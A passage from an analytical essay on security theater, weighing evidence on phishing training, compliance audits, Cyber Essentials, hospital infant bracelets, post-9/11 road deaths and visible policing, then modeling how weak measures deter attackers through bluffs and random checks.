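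The trained employees did slightly better. Averaged over all the emails, their failure rate was 1.7 percentage points below the control group's, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (odds ratio 0.905, 95 percent confidence interval 0.863 to 0.950). The content of the email mattered far more. A notice about an Outlook password fooled 1.8 percent of recipients and one about vacation policy fooled 30.8 percent, so an attacker could raise the failure rate by 29 points by switching from the first to the second.

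The benefit of training shrinks further if an intruder needs only one click. Suppose he sends 20 employees a phishing email that 14 percent of untrained staff and 12.3 percent of trained staff would click. If the employees decide independently, the chance of at least one click is 95.1 percent without training and 92.8 percent with it. In the notation used earlier, e is about 0.12 if every click does separate harm, but about 0.025 if the first click is enough.

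Employees completed only 24 percent of training sessions, and more than half of all sessions ended within 10 seconds. Those who finished an interactive session had 19 percent lower odds of failing later simulations than others in the interactive groups. More careful employees may be more likely to finish, but Ho and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the difference, because employees who finished a static training page showed no such advantage.

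The trial covered one hospital system and counted clicks, not stolen passwords. The researchers did not study whether training made employees report suspicious emails sooner, which could help even if clicks hardly fell. The error page may have made some people in the control group suspicious, in which case the comparison understates the benefit of training.

In an earlier trial, employees who were offered training after falling for a simulated phishing email clicked more often than those who weren't. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) reports on 14,733 employees of a company in logistics, finance, transport and IT services. Over 15 months the company sent each of them eight simulated phishing emails, and a random half saw a training page if they fell for one. That half clicked 3,593 times, on about 6.1 percent of the emails, and the other half clicked 3,087 times,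 on about 5.2 percent. The half offered training also entered a password or enabled macros in an attached file more often (2,730 times against 2,155).

A survey after the trial suggested one reason. Of the respondents who remembered the training page, 43 percent said seeing it had made them feel safe, and 40 percent said the company was protecting them from bad emails. If their answers are typical, the page was security theater. But only 151 of the 1,000 employees invited completed the survey. Reading the page was also voluntary, so the trial does not show what compulsory training would have done.

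In a later study by the same research group, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), Lain, Jost and colleagues sent three simulated phishing emails over six weeks to 4,554 employees of a partner company. Employees who received training did better afterward than those who received nothing, but a message that only warned of consequences worked as well as the training page. Employees told interviewers that they lacked time for the material or did not find it useful. The benefit seems to come from the reminder that phishing exists. Making the training compulsory for the employees who were easiest to fool did not significantly help them.

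In *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (2025), Rozema and Davis found that training had no significant effect on whether 12,511 employees of an American financial technology company clicked on phishing emails or reported them. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reported much more favorable results from a 12-month experiment with more than 1,300 employees of 20 companies. The success rate of simulated phishing nearly halved within six months, and employees who completed follow-up training after failing a simulation were on average 70 percent less likely to repeat unsafe actions.

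Improvement over time is hard to interpret without an untrained group for comparison. Later emails may simply be less convincing, and people who have just failed a test often pass the next one anyway. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 17 campaigns sent to 19,341 faculty and staff at an American university. Anyone who clicked saw a training page. About 80 percent of those who clicked on one email did not click on the next, compared with 91 percent of those who had not clicked and so had received no training. Without that comparison, a security manager could present the 80 percent figure as a success.

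Most of that gap reflects lasting differences between employees. After adjusting for them, Hydari and colleagues estimated that a click followed by training raised the chance of clicking on the next email by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Since every click led to a training page, they could not separate the effect of the training from that of the click. Pages that explained how phishing plays on emotion, or that urged people to report suspicious emails, largely removed the increase, but the organization's training record would look the same whichever page it used.

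### Breaches and disputed reports

Target, the American retailer, passed an assessment against the payment card industry's security standard in September 2013. In November, intruders entered its network with login details stolen from a refrigeration contractor, and by mid-December they had copied about 40 million card numbers from its checkout terminals. Target had a monitoring system that detected the malicious software and raised alerts, but its staff did not act on them in time. An assessor can confirm that a company owns such a system, but will find it much harder to establish whether anyone will respond to an alert during a holiday weekend.

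Target's assessment involved looking at its systems, but in March 2026 an anonymous writer accused Delve, an American startup that automates compliance work, of removing that step. Delve helped companies obtain SOC 2 reports, in which an outside accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's security controls, and certificates under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. In *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026) alleged that the company invented evidence and wrote the auditors' conclusions for firms that then approved them without checking. The allegations drew on a leaked spreadsheet that linked to hundreds of draft reports. According to Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal*, an analysis of 494 SOC 2 reports found conclusions written in advance.

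Delve disputes this. Its chief executive, Karun Kaushik, called the allegations "falsified" and "AI-generated", Infinity Compliance reported. The company attributed the similarity of the reports to standard industry templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. In May 2026, *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* (Chio, 2026) still treated the claims as allegations. Chio has a commercial interest in the subject because he runs a company that sells tools for checking suppliers.

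If Delve is right that honest audits also produce nearly identical reports, a customer can't tell a careful audit from an invented one by reading the report. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on a flawed certificate may nevertheless be liable for it.

These cases were chosen because something went wrong, or allegedly did, and critics found the same weakness in Power's book. They don't show whether certified organizations suffer fewer breaches than others, because that requires comparing breach rates.

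### The evidence for Cyber Essentials

The best-known figures come from Cyber Essentials, a voluntary British government scheme that began in 2014. It covers five basic technical controls, including firewalls, prompt software updates and limits on who can use which accounts. At the basic level, an organization assesses itself and an outside body verifies its answers. The higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds hands-on testing.

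Organizations with Britain's Cyber Essentials certificate are 92 percent less likely to claim on their cyber insurance than those without it, according to the National Cyber Security Centre. The number comes from the insurer that provides the free cover included with certification. When the government published an independent evaluation of the scheme in October 2024, the cybersecurity minister, Feryal Clark, said in the speech *Cyber Essentials 10 years on* that "we can now prove" it improves security. That evaluation, Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), relied partly on survey respondents' opinions of the scheme rather than counts of attacks. For example, 80 percent of respondents agreed that certification can reduce the cost of a common, unsophisticated attack, according to CyberSmart's *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report*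 (2024).

The insurance data are better evidence, but they aren't the proof Clark described, because organizations choose whether to get certified. The Record reported that just over 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible organizations held a certificate in February 2024. Those organizations probably took security more seriously than others to begin with, and might have made few claims without the scheme.

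Insurance adds its own selection effect. CyberSmart also reports an earlier NCSC figure that certified organizations made 80 percent fewer claims than uncertified ones with the same policy. The uncertified organizations had to seek out the cover, perhaps because they expected to need it. Certified ones received it with their certificate and may sometimes forget they have it, so the claims data may miss some successful attacks.

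How much this matters depends on how safe the certified organizations would have been anyway. Let R be their claim rate divided by that of uncertified organizations, and let q be what R would have been without the scheme. If the scheme removes a share e of claims, then

R = q · (1 − e)

R is 0.08 for a 92 percent reduction and 0.2 for an 80 percent reduction. The table gives e under three assumptions about q.

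| Claim rate without the scheme, relative to uncertified organizations (q) | e if certified organizations make 92% fewer claims | e if they make 80% fewer claims |
|---|---|---|
| The same (1) | 92% | 80% |
| Half (0.5) | 84% | 60% |
| One fifth (0.2) | 60% | 0% |

Certified organizations would have to have been more than twelve times safer than the others before they joined for that difference to explain the whole 92 percent figure. That seems unlikely, so the scheme probably prevents some claims, but the data don't show whether it prevents most of them. A better test would offer free certification to a random selection of small companies that applied and compare their claims with those of the applicants that missed out. Failing that, researchers could study suppliers that got certified only because a customer insisted. Clark said that organizations that require their suppliers to be certified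 have fewer incidents involving those suppliers, but customers that strict probably protect themselves in other ways too.

### When a checklist still protects

Cyber Essentials also relies on a checklist, but it is more promising than annual phishing training because its items affect attacks more directly. Once a company has installed a software update, an intruder can't use the flaw it repaired, whatever the staff think of the scheme. Training helps only if employees pay attention, remember the lesson and recognize the next phishing email, and an auditor who checks completion dates sees none of this.

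Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun also placed a warning at the top of some simulated phishing emails. Employees who saw no warnings clicked 3,964 times, while those who saw a short one clicked 1,427 times, or 64 percent fewer. The benefit in daily use would be smaller, because real filters would miss some phishing emails and flag some harmless ones. Still, an auditor who confirmed that the warnings were switched on would be checking a measure that had been shown to reduce clicks.

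Even a well-chosen security measure can stop working when attackers change their methods, so an organization has to keep comparing results, ideally against a group that doesn't use it. UC San Diego Health did this when it left a fifth of its employees untrained during a trial of phishing training. Regulators and insurers would also have to accept the results. If a hospital learns that its training barely reduces clicks on phishing links but must still report completion dates every year, it has to keep paying for the course and find the money for hardware keys elsewhere.

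## Whether making people feel safer justifies a weak measure

The net-benefit formula leaves out peace of mind, so a measure that stops no attacks is a pure loss under it, even if the measure calms people whose fear was leading them into worse dangers. After criticizing security theater for years, Schneier argued in his 2007 essay that some of it is worthwhile. In *Bruce Schneier's New View on Security Theater*, Glaskowsky (2008) welcomed the change, having thought that Schneier previously treated human psychology as irrelevant.

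### When calming people helps them

The defense of a weak measure is that people act on how safe they feel. Someone who fears a danger far more than its size warrants will spend too much to avoid it, or will do something riskier instead. A measure that brings this fear down closer to the actual risk should lead to better decisions. If the measure is cheap, those decisions can be worth more than it costs.

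Schneier argued in the same essay that security theater is still usually a bad trade. He warned that too much of it makes people feel safer than they are, and that politicians and companies can use it to avoid the hard work of protecting people.

To take account of all this, the formula needs two more terms:

net benefit = p·L·e + F − G − C

F is the value of reducing fear, including any better decisions that follow. G is the harm done when people feel too safe. For pure theater, e is close to zero, so the measure is worth having only if F is greater than G + C.

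In *Terrorism and Probability Neglect* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein explains why people's fear can be much greater than the risk warrants. When an outcome arouses strong emotion, people focus on how bad it would be and give little thought to how unlikely it is. A mother who pictures a stranger carrying off her baby may be no calmer if the odds are 1 in 375,000 than if they are 1 in 37,500. If Sunstein is right, halving the risk will do little to calm her, while a visible alarm on the baby's ankle might calm her a lot.

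### What a hospital bracelet buys

Schneier reports 233 infant abductions in 22 years, or about 10.6 a year. If a bracelet, with its share of the door sensors, cost $5 per birth, fitting all 4 million American newborns would cost $20 million a year. That is $1.9 million per abduction prevented if the bracelets prevented every one, and $3.8 million if they prevented half.

The true cost is probably higher, because the count seems to include babies taken from outside hospitals, whom a hospital bracelet could not have protected. Campus Safety's *Zero Baby Kidnappings From Healthcare Facilities Reported for 2005* (2006) gave a similar total of 237 since 1983, which covered homes as well as hospitals. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children confirmed 345 infant abductions between 1964 and January 2025, 140 of them from healthcare facilities. If that 41 percent share also applied to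 the 22 years Schneier counted, hospitals lost about 4.3 babies a year, or one in every 930,000 births. If bracelets prevented half of those abductions, each one prevented would cost $9.3 million.

It isn't clear that bracelets prevent half of infant abductions. Abductors took 11 babies from hospitals and clinics in 1991, but one in 2003, two in 2004 and none in 2005. Schneier credits most of the decline to education programs at hospitals. Dan Yaross, a hospital security official quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospital infant abductions continue to decline*, credits technology and better procedures. Neither compares hospitals that use bracelets with hospitals that don't.

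A modest amount of reassurance could still make up the difference. Schneier (2013), in *Excess Automobile Deaths as a Result of 9/11*, quotes Mueller and Stewart, who report that the US Department of Homeland Security values preventing one death at $6.5 million. Using that figure for an abduction is generous, since all three babies taken from hospitals in 2003 and 2004 came back unharmed. Preventing half of 4.3 abductions a year would then be worth $14 million, or about $3.50 per birth. That leaves $1.50 of the bracelet's cost to cover, and many mothers would pay that to worry less during their stay. Schneier based his view that bracelets calm mothers on his impressions from visiting friends on a maternity ward, not on a survey.

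### Packaging and lawsuits

Tamper-resistant packaging spread in the 1980s after highly publicized poisonings. Many people were afraid of over-the-counter medicines, although the chance of buying a poisoned bottle was minimal. This fear could itself do harm if it kept people from taking medicine they needed. Schneier argues that the seals brought their fear closer to the real risk, even though a poisoner could get past them.

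Glaskowsky watched Schneier tell this story at a conference in 2008. When Schneier got to the part about packaging, he opened a bottle of water with a tamper-evident cap, and he didn't notice the connection until Glaskowsky pointed it out. These caps let people drink comfortably from bottles they have never seen before and require almost no attention.

Schneier also argues that theater offers "real security against the legal threat". If a hospital without the bracelets is sued over an abduction, it can show the jury how rare abductions are, but the other side will put a weeping mother on the stand.

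Bracelets could save a hospital money even if they never stop an abduction. The United States had nearly 2,800 birthing facilities in 2013, according to NCMEC, so an average one delivers about 1,400 babies a year and would spend about $7,000 on bracelets. At 4.3 abductions a year nationwide, it would have a baby abducted about once in 650 years. If a jury would award $10 million more against a hospital without bracelets, buying them would save the hospital an average of about $15,000 a year in damages, twice what they cost.

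The public doesn't gain from that saving, because the award would only have moved money from the hospital to the family. The threat of a lawsuit gives a hospital a good reason to buy bracelets, but it doesn't increase F.

### Driving instead of flying

The defense also depends on excessive fear being harmful. The best evidence of this harm comes from the months after September 11, 2001, when many Americans stopped flying and some of them drove instead. Driving a dozen miles carries about the same risk of death as a nonstop flight, so anyone who drove a long distance to avoid hijackers chose the more dangerous trip.

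In *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* (2006), the German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer looked for this effect in national statistics. He argues that people go out of their way to avoid unlikely events that kill many people at once, which he calls dread risks. Airline passenger miles in October 2001 were 20 percent lower than a year earlier. Driving had been growing by 0.9 percent a year before the September 11 attacks. Growth rose to 2.8 percent in the last three months of 2001 and about 3 percent in the next nine months. On rural interstate highways, where people make many of their long trips, growth rose from 1 percent to 5.2 percent in the last three months of 2001 and returned to normal after a year.

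Fatal crashes followed the same pattern. Gigerenzer used the average for 1996 to 2000 as his baseline and adjusted it for a slight rise earlier in 2001. The 12 months from October 2001 had 1,505 more fatal crashes than expected, from which he estimated 1,595 additional deaths. That is about six times the 256 passengers who died on the four hijacked flights.

Estimates of the extra road deaths after September 11 depend on the baseline. Gigerenzer's first analysis, *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* (2004), found 353 in the last three months of 2001. Michael Sivak and Michael Flannagan, whose abstract Schneier reproduces in his 2013 post, used the trend from the first eight months of 2001 and estimated 1,018 for the same three months. Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon, in *Driving fatalities after 9/11* (2009), controlled for weather, road conditions and other factors and estimated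 327 deaths a month in late 2001, which over three months is close to Sivak and Flannagan's total.

| Estimate | Period | Extra road deaths |
|---|---|---|
| *Dread Risk* | October to December 2001 | 353 |
| Sivak and Flannagan | October to December 2001 | 1,018 |
| Blalock and colleagues (2009) | Late 2001 | 327 a month |
| Blalock and colleagues (2009) | All periods | Up to 2,300 |
| Gigerenzer | October 2001 to September 2002 | 1,595 |

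None of these researchers had data on who had given up a flight. In *An Example of the Ecological Fallacy?*, Kuss asked whether Gigerenzer had wrongly drawn conclusions about individuals from national totals. Sivak and Flannagan found that most of the extra deaths were on local roads, and that pedestrians and cyclists accounted for more than their share. People who drove long distances instead of flying would not produce that pattern. Deaths per mile driven also rose in late 2001, after falling in the same months of the two previous years, so some people may have died because drivers were under stress. Reassuring airline passengers would have prevented only the deaths caused by people avoiding flying.

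Fear of an attack is also less deadly where people have a safe alternative. López-Rousseau (2005), in *Avoiding the Death Risk of Avoiding a Dread Risk*, studied Spain after bombers killed about 200 people on Madrid's commuter trains in March 2004. Spaniards avoided trains for two months, but highway traffic and fatal accidents also fell. Gigerenzer suggests this was because Spain had less of a car culture, better public transport and long experience of terrorism. The value of calming people therefore depends heavily on what they would otherwise do.

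### How airport screening put people on the road

Longer lines and bag searches also made flying less attractive, so fear may not have been the only reason people drove. When the Cornell Daily Sun asked which reason mattered more, Daniel Simon, who helped produce the estimate of up to 2,300 deaths, said the researchers "cannot distinguish at all" between fear and the hassle of security (*Fear of Flying Leads to More Driving Deaths*, 2005). Soldiers and extra checkpoints might reduce fear, but slower screening adds to the hassle.

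In *The Impact of Post-9/11 Airport Security Measures*, the same three researchers (Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon, 2007) isolated the hassle of one measure, the screening of checked bags. Before the attacks, airports screened only about 5 percent of checked bags, and Congress ordered them to screen every one by the end of 2002. Airports started on different dates, so the researchers could compare those that had started with those that hadn't. For example, New York's Kennedy airport began in October 2002, while Atlanta began around New Year.

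Baggage screening reduced the number of passengers starting a trip by about 6 percent, and by about 9 percent at the 50 busiest airports. The drop at those airports was about 16 percent for trips under 500 miles, where driving is easiest. Passengers changing planes did not have to go through screening again, and their numbers did not fall, so something else at the same airports is unlikely to have caused the drop.

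Blalock and colleagues then estimated how many people died as a result. They put the loss at 3.2 million trips in the last quarter of 2002, with an average of 2.7 boardings each. Their earlier work suggested 15 additional road deaths for every million lost boardings:

3.2 × 2.7 × 15 ≈ 129 deaths

Blalock and colleagues call their quarterly estimate very rough. Mueller and Stewart cite the same study for a figure of 500 additional road deaths a year, which is about four times the quarterly estimate. But Blalock and colleagues could not measure the effect beyond early 2003, and they expected it to fade as airports got faster. Mueller and Stewart multiply the yearly figure by ten to reach a cost of $32 billion for 2002 to 2011, which assumes that the effect never faded.

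Screening bags for explosives offers some real protection, so these deaths have to be weighed against any attacks it prevented. They are stronger evidence against the argument that reassurance justifies a weak measure. In surveys, passengers said the new security made them feel safer, yet fewer of them flew once baggage screening began. The government also replaced private checkpoint staff with federal screeners in 2002. In a 2004 poll, 59 percent of respondents felt safer with federal screeners, but the change did not increase passenger numbers.

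The speed of inspections seems to matter a good deal to travelers. *An assessment of the impacts of inspection time* simulated travelers' choices on several routes and estimated that airlines would get 32 percent of trips if inspections took about two hours and 49 percent if they took ten minutes. By the end of 2003, seven airports had built baggage screening into the conveyor system behind the check-in counter. Passengers there lost no time to the screening, but they also saw nothing that might reassure them.

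The National Guard soldiers described earlier look better by this standard, because they stood at checkpoints without adding a step to the process. At $6.5 million per death avoided, California's 800 troops would have had to save about six lives in eight months to justify their $40 million cost. At 15 road deaths for every million boardings, that would have required roughly 410,000 boardings, or about 1,700 a day. Each soldier would have had to persuade about two people a day to fly instead of drive. That seems achievable in the autumn of 2001, if the sight of soldiers calmed people.

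### Whether visible security calms people

Visible security sometimes makes people feel less safe. The psychologist Evelien van de Veer and her colleagues questioned 209 passers-by in three fairly safe Amsterdam neighborhoods to see how they reacted to police on patrol. Women felt no safer when officers were visible, and men felt less safe, according to Resource's *Blue uniforms not reassuring everywhere*. Van de Veer attributes this to people assuming that something is going on when they see police.

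In their 2012 study, the researchers concluded that putting more officers on view "may not have the intended effect". The British Psychological Society wrote in its digest that the researchers' explanation of why men in particular felt less safe was vague. It added that earlier research had found that security cameras and neighborhood watch signs can also make people feel less secure.

Patrols are more reassuring to people who are already uneasy. *Blue uniforms not reassuring everywhere* says that police make people feel safer only in shady areas. Other researchers showed people photographs of safe-looking and unsafe-looking places, with and without people in uniform. Uniforms didn't help in the safe-looking places. In the unsafe-looking ones, people expected to feel safer when police, security guards or volunteers were present, and police on foot had the largest effect. People may react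 differently on the street than they do to a photograph. Sayer (2018), in *Police patrols and feelings of safety*, also cites conflicting research, which suggests that patrols can backfire where people already think crime is likely.

These results don't refute the main argument of Schneier's 2007 defense of security theater, because he recommends it only for people who are too afraid. They do suggest, however, that the benefit is temporary. A soldier at a checkpoint may have calmed passengers in October 2001 but reminded them of hijackers a year later, after their fear had faded.

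In 2011, Hankin, Hertz and Simon reviewed about 15 years of research on metal detectors in schools and found too little evidence to say whether they reduce violence. *Knife Crime Arches in Schools Review*, a report on British schools, still treats their review as the most influential summary of the research. Some of the studies suggested that students feel less safe in schools with detectors. One found that 7.8 percent of students in schools with detectors said they had carried a weapon there, compared with 13.8 percent in schools without, although fights were no less common. If both findings are right, metal detectors are the opposite of security theater, because they keep some weapons out but make students feel less safe. Parents may feel differently, since they don't have to walk through the detectors every day.

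There may also be better ways to build confidence. NSCR's *Blue on the street* describes the doctoral work of Tim Verlaan, a Dutch researcher who thinks police would gain more public trust by following up crime reports quickly and consistently than by patrolling visibly. Such follow-up would also make the police more useful.

### False confidence

If security theater calms people about a small danger and the danger then grows, they still feel safe and underestimate the threat. Glaskowsky reports that a member of Schneier's audience raised this problem in 2008. A defender could withdraw the measure or warn people, but that is hard with something like a bottle cap that nobody notices any more.

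False confidence does harm only when people give up a precaution that was protecting them. This may have happened in the phishing trial, where a training page seemed to make employees feel safe and click phishing links more often. A passenger who trusts a useless checkpoint has much less to give up, because he could have done little about a bomb in another passenger's bag.

A hospital bracelet is somewhere in between. According to NCMEC, a typical abductor may look for a target at a healthcare facility and then come to the family's home, posing as a health worker. The bracelet is useless once the baby leaves the hospital, and slightly more of the recorded abductions are from homes than from healthcare facilities. A hospital that explains this when it removes the bracelet can keep G small.

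Officials can be falsely confident too. *Amber Alerts As Security Theater* (Schneier, 2008) quotes an account of research on the alerts that American police broadcast when someone abducts a child. The program's supporters credited it with saving more than 400 children. The criminologist Timothy Griffin and his team examined hundreds of abductions from 2003 to 2006 and found that in most cases the alert played no part in the child's return. Alerts worked mainly in custody disputes that posed no danger to the child, and usually failed when the kidnapper intended to kill. They may still be worth issuing because they cost little, but police who believe the figure of 400 have less reason to look for something that would help the children in most danger.

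### Hygiene theater

During the COVID-19 pandemic, shops, offices and concert halls scrubbed surfaces, put up plastic screens and took visitors' temperatures. Derek Thompson, a writer at *The Atlantic*, called this hygiene theater in July 2020. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention acknowledged in April 2021 that the virus rarely spreads through surfaces, but many businesses kept scrubbing them.

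The usual objection is that such measures take resources from real protection. An owner who spends $1,000 a month on disinfecting tables has $1,000 less for ventilation, which would help against a virus that spreads through the air. This objection is weaker when the measure is nearly free or when the money would not otherwise go to protection. For example, a hospital that gives up bracelets may spend the savings on repainting the lobby.

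A more serious problem is that Schneier's defense applies to people who are less at risk than they think, and customers' fear was often justified. In 2020 an older customer who stayed out of a crowded restaurant was being sensible, and freshly wiped tables might have persuaded her to go in. In the expanded formula, F is zero because her fear was doing her no harm, and G can be large. The restaurant owner benefits from her visit whether or not it is safe, so he is a poor judge of whether her fear is excessive.

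Early in the pandemic nobody knew how much surfaces contributed to the spread of the virus, so cleaning them was a reasonable precaution. The objection applies to businesses that continued after evidence showed that surfaces contributed little.

### Whether reassurance survives an explanation

Glaskowsky defends security theater in some cases but still calls it "a kind of fraud". If a measure works only because people think it protects them, the people in charge are managing the public's beliefs without its consent. They may mean well and even save lives, but the public will find them harder to believe the next time they say something is safe.

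One reply is to give the public the facts instead. Gigerenzer recommends telling people how the risks of driving compare with those of flying, and warning them that terrorists can do further harm through the fear they cause. This would cost far less than posting soldiers and would involve no deception. But he accepts that facts will not change everyone's behavior. Probability neglect may explain why, since someone picturing a crash isn't thinking about the odds.

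Sunstein argues that a government should generally inform people rather than cater to excessive fear. When information won't help, it should respond to the fear if the benefits outweigh the costs, because fear is a real harm and leads to others. His position is close to Schneier's, but he expects officials to try honesty first. Under this approach, officials in 2001 would have publicized the risks of driving before concluding that passengers needed to see rifles in airports to feel safe.

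Jonathan Wolff, a British political philosopher, gives a reason to be careful about calling fear excessive. In *Risk, Fear, Blame, Shame and the Regulation of Public Safety* (2006), he argues that standard risk calculations neglect the cause of a hazard, so they can't show by themselves that existing safety practices are irrational. A mother may know that her baby is more likely to catch an infection in the hospital than to be abducted, and still mind abduction more, because a person would be doing it to her and the hospital would have let him in. She hasn't misjudged the odds, so a bracelet has no such error to correct. Wolff's point could justify spending more on preventing abductions than risk calculations alone would, but it doesn't support a measure that prevents none, because the abductor she objects to can still get in.

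A practical test for telling acceptable reassurance from deception is whether the measure would still calm people who knew exactly what it did. The hospital could tell a mother that an alarm will sound if anyone carries her baby through the ward door, and that abductions from hospitals are extremely rare. Both statements are true and should comfort her. Bottle caps also pass the test, since Schneier knows how little they protect and still opened his without a thought. The Kennedy Center, an arts complex in Washington, kept checking visitors' temperatures in 2021 while acknowledging that the benefit was psychological. The acknowledgment was honest, but it gave visitors who heard it less reason to feel safe.

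The case for reassurance is weakest for the soldiers with empty rifles. Passengers could take comfort from them only as long as they assumed the guns were loaded, and the government could not have corrected that assumption without also telling potential hijackers.

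## How a weak measure can still deter attackers

The National Guard's empty rifles may have deterred hijackers who assumed they were loaded. Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect to fail or to lose more than he would gain. It depends on what he believes, so a measure that would rarely catch him can still keep him away as long as he overrates it.

### The attacker's choice

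Suppose an attacker gains G if he succeeds and loses K if he gets caught, and he puts the chance of getting caught at b. (G now stands for the attacker's gain, not for the harm of false confidence.) If staying at home is worth nothing to him, his expected payoff from attacking is

(1 − b)·G − b·K

which is positive only when

b < G/(G + K)

This condition doesn't include d, the true chance of getting caught. Whether people attack depends on b, and d affects only what happens to them if they do.

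Suppose an attacker gains 1 if he succeeds (G = 1) and loses 4 if he is caught (K = 4), so he is deterred if he thinks the chance of being caught is above 0.20. A checkpoint catches 5 percent of attackers (d = 0.05), but he thinks it catches 30 percent (b = 0.3). He expects a payoff of 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5 and does not attack. If he knew the true rate, he would expect 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75 and attack, so only his overestimate deters him. Conversely, hidden sensors that catch 30 percent of attackers would not deter an attacker who thinks they catch 5 percent.

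According to *Arrested Development*, a paper on how people judge the risk of arrest, deterrence policy usually assumes that offenders weigh the drawbacks and benefits they perceive, and that their beliefs about the risk are correlated with the actual risk. A bluff relies on attackers weighing what they perceive but overestimating the risk.

Bluffs work best against people with a lot to lose, because raising K lowers the threshold. But a heavy penalty does little if the attacker is confident of escaping. At b = 0.01, K would have to be more than 99 times G to deter him. The penalty also means little to someone who is ready to die. He may mind only the wasted effort, and if that makes K equal to 0.25, the threshold rises to 0.80. If he would welcome arrest for the publicity, K could be negative, and then even certain capture would not deter him.

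### How a bluff wears off

People revise their beliefs about the risk as they learn what happens to those who take it. Matsueda, Kreager and Huizinga studied high-risk young people in Denver over several years and found that their perceived risk of arrest followed a Bayesian model, in which a person combines an earlier belief with new experience. Piquero, Mulvey and Schubert report that, in a seven-year study of more than 1,300 serious juvenile offenders, participants raised their estimate of the risk only slightly after an arrest.

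One simple way to model this is a Beta distribution, which describes a belief about an unknown probability by means of two counts. An attacker with a Beta(3,7) belief thinks as if he had watched ten attempts and seen three of them fail. His average estimate of the chance of getting caught is 3/10, or 0.30. Each time he tests the defense and nothing happens, he adds one to the second count. After n unpunished probes his estimate is

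b = 3/(10 + n)

| Unpunished probes | Estimated chance of getting caught |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 0.19 |

With a threshold of 0.20, the attacker is indifferent after the fifth probe and attacks after the sixth. If the true chance of being caught is 5 percent per probe, he has a 74 percent chance of getting through all six unpunished (0.95 to the sixth power). At 30 percent, that falls to 12 percent, so he would seldom mistake a real defense for a bluff.

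If guards catch the attacker once in the six probes, his estimate of the chance of being caught is 4/16, or 0.25, and he needs five more probes without being caught before an attack looks worthwhile. But the more he probes, the closer his estimate gets to the true rate, whatever he believed at first. The guards could hold it at 0.20 indefinitely only by actually catching him one time in five.

A belief that rests on more evidence takes longer to change. An attacker with a Beta(30,70) belief also starts at 0.30, but he thinks as if he had watched a hundred attempts, so it takes 51 unpunished probes for his estimate to fall below the threshold.

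### What makes a bluff last

An attacker who believes the bluff has little reason to test it if failed probes carry a heavy penalty. With a Beta(3,7) belief, he thinks he has only an 18 percent chance of getting through six probes unpunished. If he loses 4 with each failure, he would face an 82 percent chance of losing at least 4 to reach a point where an attack is worth 0.06 to him. He therefore doesn't probe, and never learns that his real chance of getting through all six was 74 percent.

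A weak measure loses its deterrent effect when attackers can test it with little risk. If a guard lets people hand over a forgotten penknife and walk on, an attacker can test whether the guard finds penknives at almost no risk. He can then risk a serious penalty only on the attempt that matters to him.

An attacker also needs more testing when the penalty is larger. If K is 9 instead of 4, the threshold is 0.10, and one with the same Beta(3,7) belief needs 21 unpunished probes instead of 6.

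A weak measure's power to deter depends as much on how fast news spreads among thieves as on how often any one of them tries. Six thieves who each probe once and share their results learn what one thief learns from six probes. If they never talk, each still believes the chance of getting caught is 0.27, and all six stay away. The defender benefits when failed attempts get more publicity than successful ones, as they often do where the police announce arrests and thieves keep quiet. An online forum where people boast about what they got past a guard has the opposite effect.

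A weak measure must also catch some attackers, because one that never catches anyone stops deterring an attacker after enough attempts. At a threshold of 0.20, one catch makes up for four escapes. Occasional catches keep some attackers overestimating the measure, especially if new attackers keep arriving who know about the arrests but not the escapes.

### Displays that anyone can copy

Homeowners want burglars to think they have an alarm, whether or not they do. An alarm company's window sticker is weak evidence of an alarm because it costs a few dollars either way. A costly signal is informative because someone without the claimed quality would find it too expensive. If keeping burglars away is worth V to each homeowner, a signal distinguishes those with alarms from those without when it costs less than V with an alarm and more than V without one.

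The sticker can still deter burglars if enough of the houses that display one have alarms, and the same applies to security cameras. Suppose a live camera leads to the thief's arrest 60 percent of the time and a dummy never does. If the thief can't tell them apart and knows that a share h of the cameras are live, then b = 0.6·h. This stays above the threshold of 0.20 as long as more than a third of the cameras are live, so the cameras can still deter him when there are nearly two dummies for each live one.

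If more owners buy dummies, b drops below the threshold at every camera. Live cameras then stop deterring thieves too, although they will still catch some of those who come.

Owners of real cameras can regain the deterrent effect by doing something that owners of dummies can't, such as publishing footage of a thief. But the footage may also show other thieves where the camera points. An owner of dummies is better off saying nothing. Hawaii's National Guard did much the same when it refused to say whether its soldiers' guns were loaded, and the refusal was more useful because many other states had confirmed that their soldiers' guns were.

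### Random checks at Los Angeles airport

Unlike a bluff, a random check can deter attackers who know exactly how it works. The police at Los Angeles International Airport had too few officers to check cars on every road into the airport at all times. They used to alternate their checkpoints, so a checkpoint that was active one day was inactive the next. Anyone who watched for a few days could choose an unguarded road.

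Suppose the police have two roads to guard and one checkpoint, which catches 60 percent of the attackers who drive through it. If they alternate the checkpoint between the roads, an attacker can wait until his road is open and face no risk. If they choose the road by coin toss each morning, after he has committed to one, his chance of being caught is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 on either road. With G = 1 and K = 4, that risk is enough to keep him at home, so the police deter him without hiring more officers or deceiving anyone.

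Choosing which road to guard by an even coin toss can fail if one road leads to a more attractive target. Suppose success on the first road, which leads to a crowded terminal, is worth 2 to the attacker. The threshold there is 2/6, or 0.33, so the 0.30 chance of getting caught under the coin toss is too low to deter him. If the police guard that road on 60 percent of days and the other on 40 percent, his chance of getting caught is 0.36 on the first and 0.24 on the second, which is enough to deter him from both attacks.

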